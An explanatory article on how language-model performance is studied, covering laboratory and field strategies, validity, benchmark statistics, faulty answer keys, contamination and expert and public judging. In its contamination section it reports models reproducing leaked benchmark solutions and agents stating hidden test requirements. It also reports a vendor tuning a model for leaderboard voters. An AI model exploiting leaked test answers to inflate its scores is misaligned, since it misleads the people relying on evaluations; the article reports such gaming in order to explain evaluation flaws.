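# Laboratory and field studies of language model performance, and why field evidence is scarce

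## What kinds of study measure a language model's performance?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. People use LLMs to answer questions, write software, summarise documents and hold conversations. Researchers measure how well the models do this work in several different ways. Some score a model's answers against a list of correct ones, and others ask experts to rate the answers. Some simulate a workplace and observe what happens, while others go to a hospital or call centre where people already use the model. Any of these studies can produce a number that people quote as the model's performance, but the numbers measure different things.

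Suppose a hospital is thinking of buying a program that uses an LLM to draft doctors' notes from the audio of medical consultations, and wants to know how good it is. One researcher might play it a hundred recorded consultations and count the drugs missing from its drafts. This is a laboratory evaluation, a study in a setting the researcher builds, and in this case it tests the model with nobody using it. Another researcher might give the program to half of the hospital's doctors and measure whether they finish work earlier than the others. Results from real workplaces like this one are field evidence. The program could do very well on the recordings and still save the doctors no time, because they reread every line before signing.

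### The trade-off between breadth, precision and realism

Researchers who study software tools faced this variety before LLMs became common, and they borrowed a way of organising it from social science. *The ABC of software engineering research* (Stol and Fitzgerald, 2018) adapts Joseph McGrath's scheme from the 1970s and 1980s for classifying the common methods of behavioural research. The letters stand for three things a researcher wants from a study. A is breadth over actors, meaning that the finding holds for many people, organisations or systems beyond those studied. B is precise measurement and control of behaviour. C is realism of context, meaning that the study takes place under ordinary working conditions.

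McGrath argued that no study can maximize precision, realism and breadth together, because the steps that raise one lower the others. A researcher who wants to time a doctor's corrections to the second will put the doctor in a quiet room with a screen recorder and a prepared case, which loses the realism of a clinic. Observing the doctor in an undisturbed clinic keeps the realism, but the researcher must accept interruptions and help from colleagues, and learns about only one clinic. A questionnaire can reach two thousand doctors, but it collects only a few answers from each, and they answer away from the work being studied. Diesing's *How Does Social Science Work?* quotes McGrath's description of a dilemma with three horns, in which a strategy that avoids two by compromise "gets impaled, to the hilt, on the third horn". Finkel, Eastwick and Reis likewise argue that no method in psychology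 does best on every feature of good science.

This argument rests on how methods work, and it applies only to maximizing a study's strengths. It does not rule out improving a study on two counts at once if someone will pay for it. A trial of the notes program in forty clinics has more breadth than a trial in one, and it doesn't have to lose much realism. Diesing makes the related point that researchers can nearly always get more precision or a more representative sample, but at a steeply rising cost.

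*The Who, What, How of Software Engineering Research* (Storey, Ernst and colleagues, 2019), a rival adaptation of McGrath, splits B into control over what people do and precision of the data. The distinction suits software well, because a clinic's record system, for example, may log every correction to a draft with a time stamp and disturb nobody. Researchers then have precise data without any control over who used the program or why. If B is split this way, realism conflicts mostly with control rather than with precision.

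### Four settings and eight strategies

In *Guidelines for Conducting Software Engineering Research*, Stol and Fitzgerald divide research settings into four types and put two strategies in each. A strategy here is a family of methods with similar strengths and weaknesses. An interview is a way of collecting data rather than a strategy, and can be used in more than one strategy.

Field studies and field experiments both take place in natural settings, which exist independently of the research. In a field study, also called an observational field study, the researcher changes nothing. For example, a researcher might sit in a clinic that already uses the notes program, watch what the doctors correct and what they leave unchanged, and interview them afterwards. In a field experiment, the researcher intervenes, for example by deciding which doctors in the clinic get the program this month and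 comparing their notes with those of their colleagues. Stol and Fitzgerald compare the field study to a jungle and the field experiment to a nature reserve, where someone has put up fences.

Contrived settings exist only for the study. An experimental simulation imitates the real place. For example, practising doctors might use the program while seeing actors who play patients in a mock consulting room. The likeness can be close or remote. In one of Stol and Fitzgerald's examples, nine professional programmers worked on bug reports from existing applications; in another, participants traded coloured shapes. Trading shapes is realistic enough for studying how groups cooperate, but when the behaviour depends on the task, the task has to be realistic, so the actors would need believable illnesses. A laboratory experiment is less realistic but gives the researcher more control. The researcher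 plays the program the same fifty recordings under fixed conditions and counts its errors, or has medical students write notes from the recordings, some with the program and some without.

Judgment studies and sample studies take place in neutral settings, where the location doesn't matter as long as it doesn't distract anyone. For a judgment study, the researcher would show a set of drafts to a small panel of experienced doctors and ask for their verdict. The panel need not represent all doctors, because the researcher wants an answer that holds across the experts' responses. A sample study collects a little information from each of many sources, for example by sending a questionnaire to doctors across the country or taking a few facts from each of ten thousand stored notes. Its weakness is that researchers have to use whatever data they can get. Stol and Fitzgerald mention that response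 rates below 30% are not unusual, and that stored records contain what somebody chose to store.

The remaining type of study is non-empirical, meaning the researcher makes no new observations of the world. In formal theory, the researcher would combine earlier findings into a general account, for example of when people check a machine's draft and when they accept it without checking. In a computer simulation, the researcher would model a clinic, specifying patients per hour, minutes saved per note and the share of drafts that need correction, and then run the model under different conditions.

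Such a model is only as good as its assumptions. Stol and Fitzgerald give an example from software development, in which teams around the world pass the work on at the end of each day. In a simulation without barriers of language and culture, this arrangement cut development time by 70% compared with a single site. When the researchers added those barriers, it did considerably worse than a single site.

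Sample studies have the greatest potential for breadth, laboratory experiments for precision, and field studies for realism. Choosing a strategy does not guarantee that a study will achieve that potential. For example, a survey that only enthusiasts answer has little breadth, even if many of them respond.

### Where studies of language models fit

An answer-key test scores a model's outputs, with no user present, against answers or labels that researchers treat as correct, called ground truth. A benchmark is a published test of this kind. The ABC framework classes such a test as a laboratory experiment with software as its subject. *Empirical Formal Methods* (ter Beek and Ferrari, 2022), a guide for researchers who use mathematics to make software dependable, describes how to run one. The researcher chooses a quality to measure, for instance effectiveness, and defines it as something countable,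 such as the share of known bugs that a tool finds. The researcher then runs the tool on a set of problems that represents its intended use and compares its score with a baseline, such as an older tool or guessing. The study of the hundred recordings has this design, with drugs instead of bugs.

Using real data does not make a laboratory test a field study. Stol and Fitzgerald complain that many papers describe laboratory experiments as "real-world case studies" because the data or the system came from a company. A test on recordings from a working clinic does not take place in the clinic, and nobody will treat a patient based on the model's draft.

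Labels can be unclear in other ways too. *Comparing Open-Source and Commercial LLMs for Domain-Specific Analysis and Reporting* (2025) carries the ABC label of a field study, which leaves its setting unaltered, but it also follows design science, in which researchers build a tool and evaluate it. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because introducing a new tool into a workplace alters it. Stol and Fitzgerald's framework covers only the evaluation of solutions, not how they are built.

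Storey and colleagues reserve the term "laboratory experiment" for studies with human participants. They put work done entirely on a computer, which would include a benchmark, in a separate class called "data strategies", partly because some researchers call a data study "controlled" when they only mean that its data are precise. This division is useful for LLMs because testing a model alone and testing people who use it give different answers. Stol and Fitzgerald's category of laboratory experiment covers both. *A Disruptive Research Playbook for Studying Disruptive Innovations* (Storey et al., 2024) applies the scheme to generative AI and recommends that researchers choose strategies that involve people directly where they can.

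Studies with simulated users are hard to classify. A simulated user is a program, usually another LLM, that plays the person talking to the tested model. For the notes program, it might supply the patient's side of the consultation. Stol and Fitzgerald class computer simulation as non-empirical, and cite McGrath's reason that "no new behavior transpires during the run of the simulation". That reason applies to the model clinic above, where every result follows from the figures and formulas the researcher put in, but not to the notes program, which is the real product and whose drafts nobody wrote in advance. Storey and colleagues count computer simulations as empirical, which removes the contradiction but leaves open what the observations are evidence of. It seems best to treat the tested program's behavior as an observation, as in any laboratory experiment, and the simulated patient as an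 assumption. If the program garbles the words of a simulated patient who speaks in tidy sentences, the researcher has found a fault. If it records them correctly, the researcher still knows little about how it will do with patients who mumble, ramble and contradict themselves.

### How a study shows cause

Suppose that doctors with the notes program finish work half an hour earlier than doctors without it. The program may be the cause, or the doctors who volunteered for it may have been quicker to begin with or had fewer patients. To find out, the researcher needs a control group of people, tasks or sites that work without the program, and a fair way of deciding who belongs to it. Random assignment makes that decision by chance, so quick and slow doctors are equally likely to land in either group. Apart from the program, the groups then differ only by chance, and these differences tend to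 be small when the groups are large. Mutlu's *Methodological Choices*, a set of university lectures that draws on McGrath, makes random assignment a condition of a true experiment.

Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that the treatment, here the program, caused the difference in outcome (Felderer and Travassos, 2019, *The Evolution of Empirical Methods in Software Engineering*). Random assignment is the main way to achieve it, but is not enough on its own. Ter Beek and Ferrari give the example of people who do a task with one tool and then repeat it with another. They already know the task the second time, so the effect of practice is credited to the second tool. The same problem would arise if a doctor wrote up a consultation unaided and then wrote up the same one with the program. Assigning each doctor to only one condition removes the problem. Using a different consultation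 for each round and randomizing which condition comes first would also remove it.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks, places and times. It depends on who and what the study included, and random assignment does not improve it. A researcher can randomly assign the forty keenest doctors in one teaching hospital to two groups and get a trustworthy answer about keen doctors in a teaching hospital. To generalize to all doctors, the researcher needs something close to a random sample of them, which is separate from random assignment. Ter Beek and Ferrari describe a persistent trade-off between internal and external validity, which largely restates McGrath's dilemma.

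Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability or benefit it is supposed to measure. If a researcher counts missing drugs and reports the result as "note quality", a draft that lists every drug but attributes one to the wrong patient gets full marks. Neither random assignment nor a larger sample will fix this problem.

### What to measure, and how to read the result

A process measure records how the work went, such as how complete a clinical note is or how long it took to write. An outcome measure records whether the work achieved its purpose, which in medicine is usually to benefit the patient's health. Researchers often settle for process measures because outcomes may take months to appear, depend on much besides the note, and require very large studies when they are rare events. Process measures are a reasonable substitute where there is good evidence that the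 process affects the outcome. Without that evidence, an improvement in the notes may not benefit patients.

Many studies report an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an event in two groups. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 100 notes written with the program lack an important fact, against 20 of 100 written without it. The odds of a faulty note are 10 to 90 with the program and 20 to 80 without it, or about 0.11 and 0.25. Dividing 0.11 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of about 0.44, where 1 would mean no difference. Faulty notes are half as common with the program, however, not 0.44 times as common. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two shares when the event is rare in both groups.

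Another hundred notes would give a somewhat different result, so researchers report a confidence interval, a range of effect sizes compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. By the standard approximation, the interval around 0.44 runs from about 0.20 to 1.01. It just includes 1, which means no difference, so the data are compatible with a large benefit and, barely, with none. With ten times as many notes and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to about 0.34 to 0.58 and exclude 1. Both calculations treat the notes as independent. Notes by the same doctor tend to resemble one another, so an interval that accounted for this would usually be wider.

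When a tool's output depends partly on chance, ter Beek and Ferrari recommend running each test several times and reporting confidence intervals over the runs. This advice applies to most LLMs, which can give different replies to the same request.

### What to expect of a single study

Reviewers often fault a study for the limits of its research strategy. In Stol and Fitzgerald's examples, reviewers criticise a case study because its findings cannot be generalised statistically, and reject an experiment because its participants were students solving toy problems. Stol and Fitzgerald consider such criticism unreasonable. A field study cannot provide breadth and is not meant to, so its lack of breadth is not the researcher's failing.

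The principle protects studies, but not every conclusion people draw from them. The absence of patients does not make a test on a hundred recordings defective. Critics can fairly object, however, if the company uses that test to advertise shorter working days, or if the answer key is full of mistakes that a careful researcher could have corrected.

Stol and Fitzgerald recommend planning studies as a programme, since one research strategy may supply what another cannot. They describe the doctoral research of Ann Barcomb, whom they supervised, on people who contribute to open-source software only occasionally. Barcomb interviewed 20 people from 13 communities to learn what such volunteering looks like, used 101 survey responses to test a theory of why volunteers return, and then asked 24 community managers three rounds of questions about how to manage such volunteers. Each later study addressed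 a question the previous one had left open. All three were on the broad, general side of the framework, and none was an experiment or a field study. Stol and Fitzgerald name the lack of a close look at a single project as a limitation.

A researcher studying the notes program might begin by testing it on recordings, which is cheap and shows which errors are common. A second study could test whether doctors in a mock consulting room catch those errors. A field experiment could then measure the program's effect on working hours and on patients, and observation in a few clinics could help explain that effect. Cost and safety determine this order as much as logic does, because a program that leaves drugs out of its notes when tested on recordings should not be used in a clinic.

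## What does a test against known answers show?

When a company releases a new language model, most of the scores it publishes come from answer-key tests, which work much like school exams. GSM8K, for example, is a benchmark designed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It contains thousands of grade-school word problems written by people, each with a number as its reference answer. A researcher sends every problem to the model with the same instructions and picks the final number out of each reply. The model earns one point if that number matches the reference answer and none otherwise. Its score is the average over all the problems, which the researcher can compare with the scores of other models.

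Each step involves choices that can change the score. GSM8K's makers gave their model a calculator because they were interested in reasoning, not arithmetic. Without the calculator, a model that reasons equally well might score lower. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting the model reply with an expression, such as 12 × 7 + 3, which the scoring program then works out. For this review, 29 specialists read 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. It leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

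### Scoring the outputs

Under exact match, an output is correct only if it is identical to the reference answer. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks used this method and 40.7% used no other. It suits numbers and multiple-choice letters, but researchers still need a rule that treats "0.5" and "1/2" as the same answer. It is useless for clinical notes because two accurate notes of the same consultation will almost never have the same wording.

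Computer code also has many correct versions, but a researcher can check it by running it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each taken from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a change. The scoring program applies the change and runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and others check that whatever worked before still works. The model gets the point only if every test passes, but passing them all does not guarantee that the project's maintainers would accept the code.

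For tasks that involve finding things, researchers use precision and recall. Suppose the hundred recorded consultations from the hospital example mention 200 drugs, and the notes program lists 190, of which 180 are right. Recall is the share of the mentioned drugs that the program found, 180 out of 200 or 90%. Precision is the share of its listed drugs that are right, 180 out of 190 or about 95%. A program that listed every drug in the pharmacy would have perfect recall but very low precision. The bug-finding measure from ter Beek and Ferrari is a form of recall, so it doesn't count false alarms.

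The F1 score combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum, which gives about 92% here. Bean and colleagues used an LLM for the first sorting of papers for their review, and its F1 score was 84% against human labels on a sample of 50. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit a hospital, because a missing drug and an invented one can do different kinds of harm. If an answer key can't define a good output, researchers have to ask judges.

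### How far chance can move a score

Suppose a model gets 85% of 500 questions right. Its score would vary slightly from one set of 500 similar questions to another, and the standard error estimates by how much. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.85 × 0.15/500), or about 1.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, about 3 points, so it runs from roughly 82% to 88%. Halving its width would take four times as many questions.

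Miller (*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, 2024) justifies the formula by treating the questions as independent random draws from an unlimited pool of similar ones. Benchmarks often break that assumption, for example by asking several questions about one passage. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that accounting for these groups of related questions raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

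A model's score also varies by chance because the model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise, and calls the variation that comes from which questions were sampled data noise. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise, but only adding questions reduces data noise. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Collecting four answers per question instead of one then halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds.

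The wording of the prompt also affects the score, as does the choice of judge when an LLM does the scoring. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, in two applications, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that accounted for such choices. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

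### Comparing models on the same questions

Suppose a rival model scores 81%. If each model had answered a separate set of 500 questions, the 4-point difference would have a standard error of about 2.4 points and a 95% interval from −0.6 to 8.6. The rival could be just as good but have been given harder questions by chance.

If both models answer the same 500 questions, neither can get a harder set by chance. For example, both might get 383 right and both get 53 wrong, while the first model alone is right on 42 and the rival alone is right on 22. Their results differ only on those last 64 questions. Scoring each question +1, −1 or 0 according to which model did better gives a variance of 64/500 − 0.04², or about 0.126. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.6 points. The interval around the 4-point difference now runs from 0.9 to 7.1 points and excludes zero,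 although the scores are the same as before.

These figures are invented, but the amount of disagreement is typical. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. The gain from pairing matters most on small benchmarks such as HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems. By Wang's calculation, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by about 11 points to be distinguished if they answer separate samples, and by 8 if they answer the same problems. Averaging repeated answers as well reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

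### What the design does well

This kind of precision depends on the researcher's ability to decide what every model sees and to keep the instructions, tools and time limits constant. Tests are also easy to repeat, because a model can answer the same question a hundred times with no memory of its earlier answers, while a doctor can't forget a case after writing it up. In daily use, however, a model may also draw on a user's earlier conversations.

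A fixed set of questions also makes it possible to compare models released months apart. On the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A year-long clinical trial would have been too slow to track this progress.

The tests are cheap compared with such a trial, but their cost is rising. *GardenBench* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of benchmarking the strongest models is rising 3- to 18-fold a year, as models produce more internal reasoning before they answer. One run of a leaderboard, with nine models on nine benchmarks, cost $40,000.

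### Wrong keys and faulty tests

All of these calculations assume that the answer key is correct. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many disciplines. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check it and could confirm only 668 questions as written. They repaired another 1,143, some of which had faults only in the worked solution, and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the repairs, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the wording or the answer had been wrong. Answers from models had helped identify the suspect questions, so the selection may account for some of that gain.

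Easier benchmarks also have wrong answer keys. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, and found 63 wrong keys, just over 1% of the questions. An error rate of that size hardly matters when models score 60%, but it can account for much of the gap between a very good model's score and a perfect one.

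A similar suspicion led OpenAI to audit SWE-bench Verified, which it had created in 2024 by having engineers filter an older benchmark. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining problems were hard or broken. It took 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In one, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a working repair that uses any other name fails. Another has tests for three faults, only one of which is in the description.

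OpenAI had picked the 138 problems because they were difficult, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is lower, at about 82 of 500, or 16%. If a model can't pass those without inside knowledge, the highest score it can get without such knowledge is around 84%, only slightly above the record at the time. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

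OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than five months later, in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. Some of the faults raise scores, because the tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution passes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems, found this to be the most common fault. It also describes a case where programmers had mistakenly made an operator named "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The benchmark's tests predate the correction, so a model that implements the operator correctly fails.

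### Questions seen in training

OpenAI's other reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified was contamination, which means that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data. The company had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce original repairs or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these required a parameter that the description left out, and the model wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software might have added it. Faulty tests increase the advantage of contamination, since a model trained on the answer is much more likely to meet an unstated requirement.

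The problem has grown since then. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites audits in which an agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps, stated hidden test requirements in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. Some base models, the raw models that developers turn into assistants, wrote out full benchmark questions and answers after seeing only a few other examples. The paper proposes publishing a second score that counts every leaked question as wrong. This score is deliberately harsh, because the model might have solved some of those questions anyway.

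Contamination distorts rankings less than scores. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares 47 public models' results on original questions and on paraphrases that test the same skill in unfamiliar words. Leaked questions raised most models' scores by similar amounts, so the order seldom changed. This is somewhat reassuring for a buyer choosing between two models, but not for a hospital that needs to know whether the notes program misses 2% of drugs or 10%.

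Keeping the questions private helps, but *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that this removes only one cause of inflated scores. An agent with web access, for example, may come across the answer during the test.

### What the score stands for

A benchmark can have a correct answer key and no leaked questions and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers need tasks they can score, and they often use ones that are already available. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12.3% of benchmarks took all their questions from readily accessible data, and another 27.0% took some. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Reused questions reflect the purposes they were written for. AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it does not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Agrawal, Chen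 and colleagues (2025) argue in *The evaluation illusion of large language models in medicine* that choices of data, tasks and metrics often prevent medical benchmarks from measuring how well a model works in practice.

A benchmark's name can also suggest a broader ability than its questions test. Most of the papers in the review defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured its target. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and nobody has separated the two skills.

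In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked several models 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A medical model given only the text of the questions scored 55.3%, higher than two systems that were also given the X-rays. Four other systems did use the images, but when the researchers swapped each X-ray for one with the opposite finding, those systems still gave the same answer to about half of the questions they had got right. Some of their correct answers evidently depended little on the image. *MIRAGE* (2026) found the same weakness in general image benchmarks, where leading models kept most of their accuracy with the images removed.

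Removing or swapping the image tests construct validity directly, but it works only when the researcher knows which part of the input should matter. For a diffuse ability such as reasoning, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) examines the pattern of scores across many benchmarks. Tests of mathematical reasoning should agree with one another more than with tests of other abilities. If models' ranks on a mathematics benchmark match their ranks on every other benchmark equally closely, the score probably reflects something more general than mathematics.

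### Ceilings and floors

A score of 97% might mean that a model always misses the same 3% of questions, or that it misses each question 3% of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary benchmarks measure what a model can do at its best (its ceiling) and hide what it does reliably (its floor). The paper's own benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and each family poses one kind of task with different details.

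Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If a model gets a question right five times out of six, its score on a single try is 83%. In a random draw of four of those six answers, at least one is certain to be right. The chance that all four are right is one third, because 5 of the 15 possible draws avoid the wrong answer. In general this chance is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where c is the number of right answers and C(c,4) is the number of ways to choose four of them. Kelly and colleagues multiply the chances for the four questions in a family to get the chance that all 16 answers are right, and they use this as their measure of the floor.

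The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to get all 16 answers right, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models fell from 68.7% to 18.6%. Visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with those than with text.

Much of the drop follows from arithmetic. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on every answer would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models beat that figure because their errors cluster on a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first, scored 97.8% on a single try and 97.5% when all four answers to a question had to be right. It lost most of its points on about a dozen questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all the models, such consistent failures explain about half of the shortfall, and answers that varied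 between tries explain the rest.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the ability, since they answer correctly at least once in nearly every family. This is a generous standard, because a model needs only one right answer out of 16, spread over four different questions. Better evidence for their conclusion is that a model that fails in a family usually fails on just one of the four questions. But different models often fail on the same one. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, which suggests that something in it was hard for all of them.

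The 86% does not estimate how often models fail at simple things in daily use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a panel of mostly earlier models had got wrong. There is also no comparable human figure. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, but the researchers did not ask them to repeat a question or try its variants.

The distinction between ceiling and floor is still useful because users differ in which one they depend on. A programmer who can run the model's code and ask again when it fails gets much of the benefit of the ceiling. A clinic that filed the notes program's drafts without reading them would depend on the floor, because one missing allergy could harm a patient however good the other drafts were.

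## What do human and machine judges measure?

Legal advice, business reports, slide designs and clinical notes have no single right answer, so researchers evaluate them with judgment studies, in which people or other models judge the work. In such studies, physicians have rated records from a working clinic, and software maintainers have reviewed code written by models.

### How a judgment study works

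Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the notes program writes better notes than its doctors do. The researcher draws 100 consultations at random, because a hand-picked set could favour easy cases, and collects the program's note and the doctor's note on each. The researcher then removes anything that reveals the author and shuffles the order, because judges who know that a machine wrote a note may score it higher or lower for that reason alone.

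A judge using a rubric, a written list of criteria, scores one note at a time, perhaps from 1 to 5 for completeness and again for accuracy. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two notes and picks the better one or declares a tie. Judges differ in strictness, so one judge's 3 may be another's 4. Pairwise comparison largely avoids this problem, because a strict judge is strict with both notes. But only a rubric can show that both notes are too poor to use.

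At least two judges should rate the same notes independently. The researcher should check how far they agree before combining their ratings into an average score or a share of comparisons won.

### Measuring agreement

Two judges who mark notes as pass or fail will sometimes agree by chance. Suppose each passes 70 of the 100 notes, and they give the same verdict on 80. If each had passed notes at random at that rate, both would pass a given note with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both would fail it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they would agree 58% of the time.

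Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here κ is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these judges achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. Suppose two judges each pass 95 of 100 notes and agree on 92. The agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so kappa is only about 0.16. The judges agree on just one bad note, and each fails four others that the other judge passed. The 92% agreement therefore offers little reassurance to a hospital that mainly wants to catch bad notes.

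Two judges may agree because they both overlook the same kind of error, so high agreement doesn't prove that they are right. Careful judges may also disagree because they want different things from the same text, as a surgeon and a family doctor might when reading a clinical note. The average of their scores may then not reflect either doctor's opinion.

### Turning votes into a ranking

When there are many models, judges can't compare every pair often enough to rank them directly. The Bradley-Terry model fills the gaps by giving each model a single positive number, its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

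P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Suppose A beats B in three of every four comparisons, so A's strength, a, is three times b, and B beats C in two of every three, so b is twice c. Then a is six times c, and A should beat C in six of every seven comparisons, or 86%, even if no judge has compared them. Real votes are not this consistent, so a program searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

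Leaderboards usually report strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus a constant. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 means about 91%. The constant is arbitrary, so a rating doesn't measure whether a model's work is good enough to use. The formula also describes each model with a single number, which fails if, for instance, one model writes better code than another but worse letters.

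### Experts comparing finished work

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies pairwise comparison to professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built its 1,320 tasks from their own work in 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product, such as a revenue forecast. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

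For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's product with the professional's. The products were unlabeled, and each comparison took over an hour. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok.

The researchers scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two experts' scores. The experts agreed 71% of the time. Two graders tossing coins, with no ties, would agree 50% of the time, so 71% corresponds to about 0.42 on the kappa scale. Experts in the same job evidently often disagree about which of two products is better. Averaging over many gradings reduces the effect of this disagreement on a model's overall score, but one expert's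 verdict is weak evidence about any particular product.

In this first round, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. It did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy, such as correct calculations. Graders cast a single vote covering both qualities, and a buyer may weigh them differently. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and a prompt telling it to check its files before submitting them raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

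Scores have risen a lot since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because ties count in full, a model exactly as good as the experts would score somewhat above 50%, but these scores are far above that.

By July OpenAI was reporting a different measure, GDPval-AA v2, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Language models compare the work products, and the result is given as an Elo rating. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 1,760, GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,748 and GPT-5.5 at 1,494. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* puts human experts' work at roughly 1,000 on this scale. By the usual Elo formula, GPT-5.5 should then beat human work about 95% of the time, well above its 84.9% in April, even though that figure counted ties as wins. Readers can't convert scores on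 one measure into scores on the other, although the two share a set of tasks and a name.

A newer model can score lower than its predecessor. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA v2, although Astra was 6 points ahead on the firm's overall index. At that 45-point gap, the judges would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have put less effort into finishing touches. On another of the firm's tests, which scores analysis and presentation separately, Astra did better than Sol on analysis but worse on presentation.

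### Letting the public vote

Public leaderboards avoid the expense of expert graders by collecting free votes from visitors. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a visitor types any request, reads replies from two models and votes for the better one before seeing the models' names. The site collected more than two million votes on over 150 models in its first year and ranked the models with the Bradley-Terry method. Visitors write their own requests, so developers have no answer key to memorise.

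Developers can, however, learn what voters like. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, took second place on Chatbot Arena. The version Meta released to the public later ranked around thirtieth. Later that month *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, argued that the site's rules favoured large companies, which could test many versions in private and publish only the best result. The paper counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4.

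Choosing the best of several results inflates a score even if nobody tunes anything. If ten versions are equally good, the luckiest will on average score about 1.5 standard errors above its true rating. The site's operators replied that every developer was free to submit more versions, and that new votes after a model's release correct for a lucky start. New votes do correct for luck, but probably not for tuning, because new voters will probably like the same things as the old ones.

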